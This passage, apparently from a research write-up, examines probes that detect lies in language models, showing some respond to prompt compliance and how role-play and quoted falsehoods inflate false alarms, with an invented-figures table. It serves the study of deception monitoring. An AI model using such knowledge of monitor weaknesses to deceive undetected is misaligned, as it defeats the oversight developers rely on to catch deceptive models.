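Two of the probes fall below chance once the prompt no longer reveals the label. Under a flat-earther prompt, "the Earth is flat" is both false and what the prompt calls for, so a probe that responds to compliance will rate it as honest. The last column suggests that most of these probes respond to compliance. Even the probe trained on plain true and false statements usually ranked wrong answers that followed the prompt above right answers that didn't.

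The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added training questions that separate truth from the prescribed answer, much as fitting on both ally and rival trials did in the secret-bit game, so the perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. The character results are better evidence, because the probe's training data included no such characters. The probe could still be using tone, however, since the assistant's answers cite evidence and expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist's begin with phrases like "It's obvious that the government faked".

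This probe seems close to the stored-verdict detector in the first table and has the same limitation. It is meant to flag a character's false claims even when no one could mistake them for the model's own. Von Klinski and colleagues defend this on safety grounds, since a falsehood can harm a user regardless of why the model produced it. For a developer looking for models that deceive people, these flags would often be false alarms.

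### Role-play and quotation at a fixed threshold

False alarms can add up quickly. Suppose a detector monitors 10,000 answers, and its scores for ordinary honest answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of those honest answers. Suppose also that the scores for role-play, quoted falsehoods and lies have the same spread but higher averages.

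| Kind of answer (invented figures) | Number | Average score | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and honest | 9,300 | 0 | 1% | 93 |
| Role-play | 400 | 1.5 | 20% | 81 |
| Quoted falsehood | 200 | 2 | 37% | 74 |
| Lie | 100 | 3 | 75% | 75 |

Of the 323 alarms, 248 are false, so the false-alarm rate is 2.5% instead of 1%. Role-play and quotation make up only 6% of the answers but cause more than 60% of the false alarms. If they had scored like ordinary answers, 43% of all alarms would have flagged real lies, rather than 23%.

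AUROC barely reflects the problem because role-play and quotations are such a small share of the total. It is 0.98 when the lies are compared with ordinary answers alone and 0.97 when role-play and quotations are included.

A developer could instead set the threshold on a sample that contains role-play and quotations in realistic proportions. In this example, the developer would have to raise the threshold to about 2.83 to bring false alarms back to 1%, and the detector would then catch 57 of the 100 lies instead of 75.
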